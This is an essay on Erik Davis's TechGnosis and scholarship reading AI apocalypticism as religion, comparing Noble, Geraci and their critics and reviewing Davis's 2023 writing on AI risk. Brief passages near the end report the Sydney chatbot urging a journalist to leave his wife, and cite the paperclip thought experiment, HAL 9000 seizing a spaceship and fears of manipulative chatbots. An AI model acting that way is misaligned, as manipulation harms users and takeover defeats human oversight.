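# Erik Davis and the Study of AI Apocalypticism as Religion

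## What Erik Davis argued in TechGnosis

Erik Davis (born 1967) is an American writer and scholar of religion. His best-known book, *TechGnosis: Myth, Magic, and Mysticism in the Age of Information* (1998), is a history of the mystical and apocalyptic ideas people have attached to communication technology, from the alphabet to the internet. It is an early religious reading of technology, meaning that it interprets beliefs about machines as continuing, repeating or replacing religious ones. The historian David Noble published another, *The Religion of Technology*, in 1997, and the religion scholar Robert Geraci applied the approach to artificial intelligence in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Such readings have a new subject now that people who build AI systems publicly discuss whether those systems could kill everyone.

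Davis earned a degree in English from Yale in 1988, with a senior thesis on Philip K. Dick, a science fiction novelist who reported religious visions. In the early 1990s he covered music, television and technology for the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly. His *CV* lists a doctorate in religion from Rice University in 2015, seventeen years after *TechGnosis*, and short teaching engagements at places including Berkeley and the Esalen Institute, a Californian retreat centre. In *Techgnostic Times*, Davis (2023) called himself a "largely independent scholar and cultural historian".

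The book grew out of Davis's 1994 essay *Techgnosis*, which the critic Mark Dery included in his collection *Flame Wars*. Harmony Books published the full work in October 1998. Serpent's Tail reissued it in 2004 with an afterword, and North Atlantic Books published a third edition in 2015 with a second afterword. Davis overhauled the text for the third edition. He recalls cutting slang and nineties pop references and moving the book's time horizon, which he had deliberately set in "the shadow of millennium". He did not try to add smartphones or social media. Because of these revisions, the 2015 text is not a reliable guide to what he thought about computers in 1998.

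### The terms

*Gnosis* is Greek for knowledge, and in the history of religion it means a sudden, liberating insight into one's own divine origin. Gnosticism usually refers to several groups from the first Christian centuries. In the standard account, they taught that an ignorant or hostile maker built the material world, that the true God lies far beyond it, and that a spark of that God lies dormant in human beings until a call awakens it. Techgnosis is Davis's word for the mixing of information technology with mystical hopes of liberating knowledge. In the 1998 edition, he wrote that the possibility of techgnosis arises with the notion that "we are really information instead of bodies or souls". World Wide Words, a site about English usage, quotes this line to illustrate the term.

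Apocalypticism is the belief that a decisive event will soon end the present world and bring about a transformed one. The Second Coming of Christ is a familiar example. An apocalypse happens to everyone, whereas a gnostic escapes the world individually, by gaining knowledge.

Transhumanism is the view that technology can and should overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The transhumanists Davis wrote about were mostly Extropians, a libertarian circle of the 1990s whose members hoped to copy their minds into computers (mind uploading). The business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that they jokingly called the upheaval they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture".

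The same article credited the writer Vernor Vinge with the idea of a technological Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea, expects AI to match humans at everything by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045.

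Two more terms, "existential risk" and "alignment", belong to a debate that grew largely after the book came out. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The worry connecting them is that a very capable system with the wrong goals could be an existential risk.

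### The argument

Davis started from the idea that the history of religion is really a part of the history of media. *Techgnosis Afterword* (Davis, 2015) calls this a "McLuhanesque conviction", after the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. On this view, new means of communication change how people think about what a person is and where the world stops. Writing, for example, lets a person's thoughts travel without the person, and a telephone delivers a voice without a body. Davis wrote in the 2004 edition of the book that when we invent a significant new medium, "we partially reconstruct the self and its world" (quoted in Laetus in Praesens' online commentary *TechGnosis*, 2007).

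Davis next argues that a new medium opens an invisible space, which people have to imagine somehow. Myth and religion offer many images of invisible worlds and bodiless voices, so people draw on them, often without noticing. In the 1998 edition, Davis writes that "the spiritual imagination seizes information technology for its own purposes", a sentence quoted in *The Archetypes in the Machine*, a review in the religious journal *First Things*.

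Finally, Davis argued that these pictures of technology influence the technology itself. He told the writer R.U. Sirius that old religious hopes survive in a "technological unconscious" and still shape what people expect of technology (Sirius, 1998, *The god of the information age is a trickster*). His best example, in the 1994 essay, is the word "cyberspace", which the novelist William Gibson invented for his fiction and which then organised the hopes of people in journalism, law and computer science who were working on the real thing.

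This last step is the hardest to establish, and Davis did not always try. In the 1994 essay he compared computer interfaces with the art of memory, a technique in which Roman orators and Renaissance magicians stored information in an imaginary building and retrieved it by walking through the building in their minds. He said that he did not mean "to analyze lines of influence but to invoke a network of resonances". Yet the critic Simon Reynolds, in a *Guardian* review reposted as *techgnosis* (Reynolds, 2017), took him to be tracing the origin of modern data architectures to those memory palaces. The mistake is easy to make because Davis put documented influences next to mere similarities, and his prose moves too fast for a reader to keep them apart. For example, he also noted that the medieval philosopher Raymond Lull, who built a logic machine out of rotating wheels, influenced Leibniz.

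### Electricity and alchemy

Reynolds thought the second chapter, "The Alchemical Fire", was the book's best. Alchemists tried to transform matter and, in many cases, themselves. Davis argued that electricity carried three parts of their outlook into the modern world. In the wording of the 2004 edition, these were a fascination with "the vitality of bodies", a desire to spiritualise matter, and a millenarian drive to turn the earth's energies to realising human dreams.

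Davis illustrates the vitality of bodies with Franz Mesmer, the eighteenth-century physician who claimed to heal patients by directing an invisible fluid he called animal magnetism. The theory was bad physics, but in Reynolds's retelling of Davis's account, it helped lead to psychotherapy and Freud's idea of the unconscious. For spirit and matter, Davis turns to Spiritualism, the nineteenth-century movement whose members believed that the dead send messages to the living. Spiritualists drew heavily on the newly invented telegraph and Morse code, and named their leading periodical *The Spiritual Telegraph*. The millenarian example comes from enthusiasts for the telegraph itself, who hailed it as the coming of the New Jerusalem, the perfect city at the end of the Book of Revelation. Later generations hailed the telephone, radio and the internet in the same way.

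Davis gave fears about technology as much attention as hopes for it. Within a few years of Bell's invention of the telephone, one troubled man was convinced that his enemies were using it to send "fiendish suggestions" into his brain through an implant in his skull. He would probably have blamed demons in the Middle Ages, and people with similar beliefs now blame satellites and microchips.

As a contemporary example, Davis (1998) described Osmose, a virtual reality installation that the Canadian artist Char Davies made in the mid-1990s. Visitors put on electronic gear and drifted through luminous forests and dark pools. Some came out weeping, and others compared the visit to a lucid dream or an out-of-body experience. Davis thought the installation evoked something like the old animist sense of immersion in a living world, and concluded that the self "is now swaddled in electromagnetic skin".

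The case is good evidence for the second step of the argument but weaker evidence for the third. Spiritualists took their imagery from a machine that engineers had already built, and the deluded man took his from the telephone, so in both cases technology shaped belief. Davis was not writing the sort of book that would examine the letters, notebooks and funding decisions needed to show that alchemical hopes shaped what engineers later built.

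### The closing chapters

Davis argued that by the middle of the twentieth century, information had taken over electricity's role as the half-material, half-spiritual stuff of the age. If the self is a pattern of information, it might leave the body behind. The Extropians explicitly drew that conclusion, and in the 2004 edition Davis described them as planning for the day when "technology will form the ultimate escape hatch". He found a grimmer version in Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 believing that a spacecraft would collect them.

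The last chapters, beginning with "Datapocalypse", turn from private escape to the end of the world. Much of the material is conventionally Christian. The 1994 essay had already noted evangelicals who read Matthew 24:14 as a text about broadcasting, because in that verse the end comes once the gospel has reached all nations, and some who took the angels of Revelation for satellites. According to First Things, Davis found more talk online of the Second Coming than of any other ending, including what amounted to news services for rumours of the Antichrist.

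Next to this he set the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that human thought was forming a layer around the planet, the noosphere, and would converge on a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. The same review summarises the Singularity as the Omega Point "without the Christian gloss", since it too absorbs the material world and ends history as people have known it. Davis was not an enthusiast, and in the 1998 edition he called the dark side of technological globalisation "as black as pitch". In the final chapter he proposes another image, the Buddhist one of Indra's net, in which every jewel reflects all the others. The last sentence of the 1998 edition begins "Prometheus is hell-bent in the cockpit, but Hermes has snuck into Mission Control". Prometheus stole fire for mankind. Hermes is the god of messages and a trickster, and Davis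 used him throughout the book to represent the way technology surprises people who think they are steering it.

### Method

Davis neither debunked these beliefs nor recommended them. In a 1999 interview with Crawford, in *TechGnosis*, he said of any curious belief system, "I am more interested in how it works than I am ..." He compared this approach to using camera filters, looking at the world for a while as a conspiracy theorist or a conservative Catholic sees it and letting the view make sense on its own terms. He admired McLuhan for working as an exegete, reading a technology much as a scholar reads scripture.

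Davis treated science the same way, or at least the worldviews people make out of it. In the 2015 afterword, he wrote that religious visions are "stories and constructions", and that reductive naturalism and economic pragmatism are too. He considered facts special because constructing them takes careful methods, but people still construct them. Reynolds admired the book but thought this was its one flaw. He objected that spirituality and science both involve claims about how the world really is, and that an irony that makes every assertion provisional undermines both. The objection is strongest for forecasts, because describing the longing behind Kurzweil's date for human-level AI doesn't help determine whether the date will turn out to be right.

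In 2023, Davis wrote that TechGnosis "did not dwell much on artificial intelligence per se" and that "predicting the future was never my aim". He likened himself to science fiction writers, who mostly dislike being taken for futurists. Even when he put on what he called his "pointed prophet's hat" in the interview with Sirius, he gave machine consciousness only one sentence. He thought it would stir up "fears, fantasies and polytheistic projections" as people fell into treating their machines as persons. This was a shrewd remark about the people who use machines, but it didn't predict what the machines would be able to do. He expected "the real questions" to come from biotechnology and genetic engineering.

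### Reviews, and the trouble with "gnostic"

Early reviewers mostly acknowledged Davis's learning but disagreed about whether the book was coherent. Publishers Weekly's *Techgnosis* (1998) found his position "sometimes opaque" but the book "an exhilarating ride". Kirkus Reviews' *TECHGNOSIS* was harsher, calling it a "challenging mishmash" with too many pages on Scientology and Heaven's Gate and too few on the technology itself. Its reviewer thought Davis would have done better to expand any one chapter into a book. A *Newsday* critic detected "the stink of the bong", a phrase Davis now quotes with pleasure. Davis says the book got little attention during the internet boom and then slowly found a cult readership. It has stayed in print, and CCCB Lab's *Erik Davis* counts seven translations. The writer Rob Doyle devoted a long essay to it, UnHerd's *pagan gods rule the digital age* (2023).

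Historians of early Christianity have raised a more serious problem, though not with Davis in mind. *Cybergnosis* (Martinjak 2025) reviews their case. Nobody in antiquity spoke of "Gnosticism"; the English philosopher Henry More coined the word in 1669. Michael Williams argued in 1996 that the term obscures how varied the texts are. Karen King added that it preserves the church fathers' polemic against their rivals, and in 2019 Einar Thomassen proposed giving up the idea of a single Gnosticism. If they are right, comparing modern programmers to the Gnostics explains little, because there was no single Gnosticism to compare them to.

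Martinjak also thinks the likeness is false where it looks closest. Valentinus, a second-century Christian teacher, held that saving knowledge purified the heart so that a person could see God. Someone who wants to upload their mind wants to leave the body, and would not need to become better or wiser to do so.

Davis can fairly answer some of this criticism. He separated the ancient movement from the looser modern mood, as both Kirkus Reviews and First Things noted. In the 2004 edition, he called Gnosticism "hardly the only passageway" into the patterns that interested him. He was not claiming that programmers had inherited a doctrine. Martinjak's article uses the word even more loosely, eventually applying it to a universal human search for knowledge.

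Other scholars have found the comparison useful too. The Dutch sociologists Aupers and Houtman wrote of "cybergnosis" in *'Reality Sucks'* (2004). *The Disappearing Human* (2017) likens transhumanism to ancient Gnosticism because both seek freedom from the constraints of nature. In *The Machine in the Ghost*, Burdett and Leung find gnostic overtones in the transhumanist idea of information, which they think devalues physical existence. The word "gnostic" therefore describes an impatience with the body, and a hope that the real self is a pattern that could exist without one, that independent readers recognise, but it cannot establish where that hope came from.

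It also fits some beliefs about AI much better than others. It fits mind uploading well, but not the fear that a misaligned system will kill everyone, because people who have that fear want to keep their bodies and the world they live in. If any religious comparison fits them, it is apocalypticism.

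## Noble, Geraci and Davis on technology as religion

Apocalypticism is central to the work of David Noble and Robert Geraci, while Davis treats it as one religious impulse among several. Noble, a historian of technology, had already written books on how corporations and the military shaped American industry when he turned to the beliefs of engineers in *The Religion of Technology*. He argued that for a thousand years Christians in the West had developed the useful arts (crafts and machinery) because they hoped to restore the perfection Adam lost at the Fall.

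In his introduction, which The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011) quotes at length, Noble insisted that he meant this "literally and historically". He meant that technology and religion grew up together and that technology is still full of religious belief, not that technology inspires awe as religion does or has become a new secular faith with its own priests. Scialabba, in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, contrasted Noble's book with Andrew Dickson White's 1896 history of the "warfare" between science and theology, and suggested that Noble could have called his own a history of their harmony.

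Noble (1999) began the history in *The Religion of Technology* with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena. Augustine had thought of technology as a crutch for sinful people, but Erigena held that the mechanical arts could help them recover their original likeness to God. In the twelfth century, the Calabrian abbot Joachim of Fiore divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and his writings aroused hopes of the millennium, a thousand-year reign of the saints on earth. The Franciscan Roger Bacon later connected those hopes with machinery, which he thought would also help Christians withstand the Antichrist.

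The central figure in Noble's account is Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted science to win back the dominion over nature that Adam had forfeited. Noble says Freemasons later brought this hope into the engineering profession and were the main force behind the École Polytechnique, the leading engineering school of its day. He then traces the same hope in the modern projects of nuclear weapons, spaceflight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

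The chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", goes back to Descartes, who wanted to free the immortal mind from the fallen body. George Boole, whose algebra underlies digital computing, thought that studying how the mind works brought a person closer to God. Noble found similar longings among twentieth-century researchers, some of whom hoped to move their minds into machines. One of them, Edward Fredkin, named three great steps in the history of the universe: its creation, the appearance of life and the arrival of artificial intelligence.

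Noble wrote this as a critic. He thought technologists, "lost in their essentially religious reveries", did not notice what governments and companies did with their inventions. In his view, technology no longer met ordinary human needs because its makers wanted something much larger. He wrote of the public's attitude, "We demand deliverance". He concluded that technology would threaten human survival until people separated it from its religious foundation.

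### The objection to Noble's continuity

Historians largely accept Noble's account of the early period. In December 1998 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that religion shaped early modern science, and traced much of Noble's material on the period to earlier scholars. The modern chapters are weaker, because Noble often treats religious vocabulary as evidence of religious motive. When a founder of the Human Genome Project spoke of a "vision of the grail", Noble took the remark as a sure sign that medieval Christian mythology still shaped Western minds. He read Trinity, the code name of the first nuclear test, in much the same way. The reviewer pointed out that NASA had named its projects and rockets Mercury, Saturn and Apollo, which by Noble's method would prove that the ancient gods still had a hold on modern consciousness.

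The same reviewer counted at least five things that Noble meant by "the religion of technology", ranging from hastening the return of Christ to the purely secular idea that inventions make life easier. A definition this loose includes a great many people. Christian millenarianism also does not explain why the Japanese were so inventive or how the Soviet Union got into space.

Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, thought Noble had reversed cause and effect. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, he suggested that people wanted better tools anyway and justified them in whatever terms their culture respected. In Christian Europe, an inventor who could not show that his work was godly risked being suspected of worldliness or even magic. Barnes added that the horse collar, improved glass-making and the spread of windmills all came before Joachim.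 That point is weaker than it looks, since Noble's story starts with Erigena, some three centuries before Joachim. Barnes's general suspicion still stands, because we cannot tell from a religious preface to a treatise on machines whether the author would have built them without a religious reason.

Noble's best available reply is that some of his subjects stated their religious beliefs openly and connected them with their work. Buzz Aldrin's first act after landing on the moon was to take communion. Wernher von Braun, who designed missiles for the Nazis and then for the United States, became a born-again Christian, and the general who had commanded him became a priest. Barnes accepted Noble's case for the religious engineers and astronauts but wanted to know what proportion of the whole they were, which Noble never worked out.

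The reply is weakest for AI. Noble conceded that most of the AI researchers he described "were professed agnostics or atheists", so their own piety cannot be the link between AI and religion. He also admitted that military and political pressure accounted for the huge sums spent on AI, which fits the argument of his earlier books better than the argument of this one.

Gerrie (2005), in *Techno-Eschatology*, was much kinder about Noble's research but still doubted his conclusion. The monks and reformers Noble studied consciously advocated a religious vision, yet he ended by accusing modern society at large of "blind belief" in technology. Gerrie could not see how Noble got from a few articulate intellectuals to an unconscious faith of the masses. He also objected that Noble left out Christians who resisted this vision, such as the Mennonites and the theologians who held that sin puts perfection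 out of reach. The thesis that survives these reviews is much narrower than Noble's claim that technology is "an essentially religious endeavor". It is that Christian hopes motivated some important inventors and gave many others a respectable reason for what they were doing.

### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, then at Manhattan College in New York, focused on a handful of popular science books, chiefly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and of Ray Kurzweil. He called their promise of superintelligent machines and immortality through mind uploading "Apocalyptic AI". In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism and found all three in these books. Ancient believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for God to establish a heavenly one, and expected to live there in purified bodies.

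The ancient sources include 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In them, the faithful suffer under evil powers that God will soon defeat. Geraci (2010) set out the parallels in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Moravec and Kurzweil are alienated from the body, because brains learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death. The new world is cyberspace, where machines and uploaded minds live together and software replaces the glorified, angelic body.

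The resurrection of the dead also has a counterpart. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern in the brain and that a good enough copy of the pattern is the person, so future computers could bring back the dead by simulating them. Minds would then spread through the cosmos until, in Kurzweil's phrase, dumb matter turned into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Apocalyptic writers believed that a divine plan guaranteed the end. Moravec and Kurzweil leave out God but think evolution and exponential progress in computing make their version inevitable. Geraci noted that the AI writers differ on some points. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

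Geraci's comparison is persuasive as close reading, and much tighter than Noble's search for the word "grail", because it compares whole arguments. Geraci also made a causal claim, writing that such beliefs "are the result of" the pervasive apocalypticism of Western culture. This supplies a link missing from Noble's account, since his atheists could pick up the pattern from the society around them without ever going to church. The causal claim is harder to demonstrate than the likeness, because the wish to escape death is common enough that two groups could arrive at it separately. Geraci also conceded that nobody could have predicted mind uploading from a study of ancient Christianity.

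To find out how far the ideas had spread, Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never before discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, though many of the older faculty had read Moravec's *Mind Children* and many graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci concluded that the apocalyptic imagination is inconspicuous but permeates many robotics communities. A simpler reading, that roboticists knew of these ideas but mostly did their work without them, fits the evidence at least as well. Geraci himself wrote that robotics research for the most part does not depend on religious promises, which clearly distinguishes his view from Noble's.

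He also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, through a survey promoted by the hobby site robots.net and others. Thirty percent of respondents had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. Because respondents were self-selected and reading a book does not imply believing it, the figure is evidence of little more than exposure.

His material on institutions is stronger, and shows that the ideas had reached people with budgets. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a congressional committee's 2007 report on nanotechnology discussed the Singularity. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found at a NASA research park with money from Google.

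Geraci uses Japan as a contrasting case. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, sacred power can reside in manufactured things as well as in rocks and trees. When some factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests performed rituals and workers brought offerings of flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In Geraci's view, these traditions helped the Japanese welcome robots into everyday life as they are, without needing to believe in a coming paradise. He took this as evidence that a society's religion affects how it receives machines. But Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion, and in later work Geraci accepted that government and industry had worked to build the country's reputation as a nation of robots.

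Geraci took no position on whether Moravec and Kurzweil are right. He wrote that their promises matter to public life "whether or not they are plausible". He was not perfectly neutral, though, because he called the practices of the Apocalyptic AI strand of transhumanism fraudulent. Borrowing a term from the historian of religions David Chidester, he described the strand as an "authentic fake", meaning that its practices still serve a real religious function by giving people meaning and community.

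### From promised salvation to feared extinction

The subtitle of Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) refers to "Visions of Heaven", and the authors he studied do promise salvation. People who fear extinction by AI also expect a vast change, but no heavenly world after it. They also usually hope that warnings will prevent the disaster, whereas nobody in Revelation can stop the end. Applying Geraci's pattern to fear of AI therefore needs a separate argument. His definition does leave some room for this. He wrote that people will eventually have to upload their minds "in order to remain a viable life-form", which suggests a bleak future for those who decline.

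Noble had already made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, describing the fear of annihilation after 1945 as a revival of apocalyptic thinking. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that he applied the word to any fear of nuclear destruction, "however rational".

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, took this step in 2019 with her article *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*. It appeared in a symposium in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. The symposium came out of a conference in Bedford, England, on the grounds of a former religious community whose members had believed that the town was the site of the Garden of Eden. Singler argued that both the hope and the despair are rooted in anxiety. This explains how a single technology can attract visions of both paradise and extinction. But her connection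 between AI and religion is looser than Geraci's, because it rests on a mood rather than a detailed story, and people can be anxious for ordinary reasons.

Recent writers still tend to start with the hopeful side. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) opens with the paradise that Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil. An essay on a Social Science Research Council forum calls current enthusiasm for AI the latest chapter of Noble's religion of technology and describes the Singularity as a fantasy about "a messianic robot God".

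The sharpest criticism of Geraci came from Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University, in the same symposium, for which Geraci had co-written the introduction. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali (2019) objected that Geraci wrote of "our traditionally religious concerns" without asking whom "our" included. Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. He argued that promoters of Apocalyptic AI are overwhelmingly white, male and Western, and that a theory of purified bodies should address skin, since skin is one of the main markers of race.

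Ali's second complaint was that Geraci left out the Muslim enemy against which Western apocalypticism partly took shape. Joachim of Fiore identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem in 1187, as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus, who held Joachimite views, hoped to free the city from the infidels.

Ali then went much further, proposing that talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping white people dominant. He calls the alarm they feel when others challenge their dominance "White Crisis", and he presents it as a contributing factor, not the sole cause. His evidence is thin. He cites a 2017 *Wired* article about people guarding the world against catastrophe, whose photograph showed six white Europeans. A group's make-up is worth knowing, but it does not show what purpose the group's arguments serve. To connect the Crusades to AI researchers,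 Ali would also need the kind of intermediate links that reviewers could not find in Noble. The criticism of Geraci's "we" is sound without this larger claim. Geraci's later writing discusses at length how European colonisers used the study of religion to dominate other peoples.

### Three explanations of one belief

Noble, Geraci and Davis all discuss the wish to copy a mind into a computer, but they explain it differently. Noble would trace it back through the AI researchers of the twentieth century to Boole, Descartes and the monks. Geraci compares it with 4 Ezra and Revelation, finds the same structure and infers that a Christian culture passed it on. Davis mostly thinks in terms of return, which doesn't require anyone to have inherited the wish. In the 2015 afterword to *TechGnosis*, Davis wrote that magical ideas which had gone underground in the modern West came back "like Freud's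 repressed hankerings" in technological form.

Davis did not hold to this consistently. In a passage that Ali quotes from the 1998 edition, Davis wrote that Joachim "prepared the way for thoroughly modern ideas about progress", a claim about descent that Noble could have made.

The three explanations also differ in what evidence would count against them. Biographies could refute Noble's by showing that most of the relevant engineers had no such beliefs, and for AI they very nearly show this. Geraci's would be weakened if the same hopes arose independently in a society without an apocalyptic tradition. He has since argued that Americans exported these hopes, which fits his account of where they began but also shows that people can adopt them without a Christian background. Davis's is the hardest to refute because almost any resemblance will count as a return, which makes it the most useful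 of the three for noticing resemblances but the least useful for explaining them.

They also disagree about what to do. Noble wanted to remove religion from technology. Davis thought this was impossible, because mythic currents do not "simply dissipate when we recognize their sway". But he also warned, according to Mars Hill Audio's (1999) summary of an interview with him, that people who treat technological progress as human destiny ignore the vast ecological and social harm it does. Geraci wanted the religious claims brought into the open so that the public could debate them, and he thought there are "better and worse religious viewpoints" to adopt towards robots. Noble would hardly have accepted this, since he considered the religious viewpoint to be the problem.

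### Who cites whom

In his 2010 *Zygon* article, Geraci cites Noble's book for the point that Christian millenarianism once openly drove Western technology. He also credits the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich with identifying religious aspects of research on AI and artificial life in the 1990s. The article does not cite Davis. According to Ali, Geraci's book of the same year also cites Noble, on the role of technology in the war against the Antichrist.

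Any influence of Davis on Geraci is therefore undocumented. But one bibliography does not rule out that Geraci had read *TechGnosis*, or that Davis influenced his 2008 article or his book.

Davis's 1994 essay came before Noble's book, so he did not get his basic idea there. Noble's book came out a year before *TechGnosis* and cannot have drawn on it. Davis could have read Noble in time for the 1998 edition, and easily in time for the later ones, but any influence is undocumented here too. In the afterword, Davis says that "other writers and historians" were working on these questions before and alongside him, but he names neither Noble nor Geraci.

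Ali's article cites Noble and Davis together on Joachim's importance and faults Geraci for leaving Joachim out.

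## Davis's writing on AI since 2023 and how others use his work

Davis wrote little about artificial intelligence until the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *AI EEEEEEE!!!*, published in his newsletter *Burning Shore*, Davis (2023) said he had long known about the argument that AI poses an existential risk but had avoided looking at it closely. It had felt to him like "a species of Silicon Valley hype" or a delusion of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good.

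Reviewing *Pharmako-AI* changed Davis's mind. The writer K Allado-McDowell produced the book jointly with GPT-3, an early large language model (a program that generates text by predicting the next word). After six months of further reading, Davis was "officially Freaked As Fuck". He compared the feeling to early 2020, when a few people were already babbling to their relatives about hand sanitiser, and to the first minutes of an LSD trip that is going to be stronger than expected.

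Davis chose not to present the case for extinction, though he called the predictions he was leaving out "terrifying but totally believable". The essay is therefore good evidence that someone who knows religious panics well did not think the fear of AI was merely another one, but it adds nothing to the arguments that persuaded him.

### Three senses of "weird"

In *High Weirdness*, the book that grew out of his doctoral dissertation, Davis had distinguished three senses of the word "weird". It can describe a kind of story, as in weird fiction, a kind of person, the weirdo, or reality itself when something is anomalous without being supernatural, as when physicists speak of quantum weirdness. Davis thought chatbots were weird in all three senses.

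Davis began with the stories, returning to his argument in *TechGnosis* that people turn to myth when a powerful technology arrives. His main example was the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. In one tale, Rabbi Loew orders his golem to fetch water and wakes the next morning to a flood because it does not know when to stop. Davis saw the same plot in Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and in the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the world to make them. The legend illustrates the alignment problem fairly well, since the harm comes from obeying a badly specified order. Writers with other purposes also begin with fiction. Horton (2026) opens *AI and Silicon Valley's "Spirituality Without Religion"* with HAL 9000, the computer that takes over a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001*.

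Davis worried that such stories would also mislead people who question chatbots. Early in 2023 Microsoft's chatbot, code-named Sydney, had written to the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, pointed out that Roose had asked about its "shadow self", and that people have written many stories about sinister machines that a model can imitate. Davis concluded that there is "no getting to the bottom of an AI chatbot" and that asking one to explain its reasoning only brings "more performed speech". This is a real difficulty for anyone who hopes to learn a model's aims by interviewing it, but his conclusion is too sweeping because researchers can also test how a model behaves and examine the computations inside it.

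The weirdos included both the characters companies would give their chatbots and the people who build them. Davis expected artificial lovers, simulated dead leaders and persuasive hucksters. He wrote that their success would not be evidence of sentience, because marketing and people's "latent animism" would make machines seem alive long before any were. He was afraid that systems would get better at manipulating people while their deeper goals became harder to see. He described the developers as part of a Bay Area culture that mixed psychedelics, polyamory, Burning Man and transhumanism, and in which many people had fatalistic beliefs about the Singularity.

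For the third sense, he pointed out that engineers understand the principles behind language models but cannot explain all the mechanisms that produce a surprising result. This sense is the most directly relevant of the three to the technical worry about alignment, because it is hard to vouch for the goals of a system that nobody can fully explain.

### Parrots and the Rapture

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together likely words without understanding them. Critics who used the phrase often added that talk of existential risk was part of the industry's hype. Davis had largely shared this view until a few months earlier, and he still agreed that "the hype machine is at full churn" and that current techniques might have limits.

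He now thought these critics were exposing ideology in an old-fashioned way and ignoring what the machines reveal about intelligence, language and the self. He also thought their idea of human speech was too simple. The post-structuralist theorists he absorbed in the 1980s held that language is already partly alien to its speakers and never fully under their control. He gave the critics "a snowball's chance in hell" of slowing AI down, because they appealed to a humanism that was dissolving.

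None of this shows that the critics are wrong about the models. Predicting that an argument will fail to persuade people does not make it false, and the post-structuralist point makes human speech look more mechanical without making the machines any more intelligent. Davis could have made the better reply that a system can do damage without understanding or feeling anything. He came close when he separated sentience from the question of a system's goals.

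Davis was just as unwilling to accept the opposite view, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had expressed in a tweet: "I am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Davis had some sympathy with this as an account of thinking but refused to "sweep consciousness itself under the rug".

Altman had also written an essay, "The Merge", in which he guessed that humans will either merge successfully with machines or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over control. Davis replied that people with Singularity ideas should not manage the release of AI, just as "apocalyptic Christians" should not manage public lands. A Christian who expects the Rapture soon, when Christ will take the faithful up from the earth, may see no point in conservation. Davis claimed that the United States had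 already put such a Christian in charge of public lands when Ronald Reagan made James Watt his Secretary of the Interior.

Watt is a poor example, because he told Congress in 1981 that he did not know how many generations would live before the Lord returned, and that the country had to manage its resources to leave enough for them. The comparison still makes sense without him, because someone who is sure of the outcome has less reason to be careful in the meantime. But it depends on that certainty being unjustified. If the merge were inevitable, Altman's fatalism would be realism, and Davis's only objection to it was that Altman's "narrative of determinism" left out a great deal.

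His evidence about developers in general was also thin. He asked how the culture he had described shapes AI and answered, "It's an impossible question to answer." According to a figure he cited, almost half of AI developers see at least a ten percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and he suggested that the risk might be "the ultimate thrill". A more ordinary explanation for why they continue is that many expect somebody else to build the technology if they stop. Davis could not see why anyone with real power over AI wouldn't "slam on the brakes".

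### The correction

*The Weird and the Banal* (Davis, 2023) followed less than two weeks later. Davis still expected AI to make life stranger, but readers' responses had made him think about how much of AI merely repeats the past. Police forces already used statistical models that learn from biased records and reproduce the bias. He wrote that language models shuffle "a gargantuan deck of cards that already exists", and he feared they would overwhelm everyone with mediocre approximations of mediocre work.

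This gave more weight to bias, a concern he had mostly passed over. In the earlier essay he had called worries about it "totally valid" but easier to face than the possibility that the technology "will drive everyone insane". The correction is sound about policing, but the card-deck argument is weaker, because every novel and mathematical proof also recombines existing material.

In October 2023 Davis reported that his book *TechGnosis* was among the nearly 200,000 texts in Books3, a collection of mostly pirated books that Meta and others had used to train AI. He felt "more ironically resigned than aggrieved", partly because he had spent years downloading pirated books and music himself.

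Davis has also continued to follow the possibility that AI disturbs people's minds. In March 2026 he used *Burning Shore* to recommend Jules Evans's account of a British psychiatrist who went "mystically bonkers with AI", wrote a great deal of metaphysics and may have healed himself in the process. A single case with such an uncertain outcome is weak evidence for a prediction about everyone.

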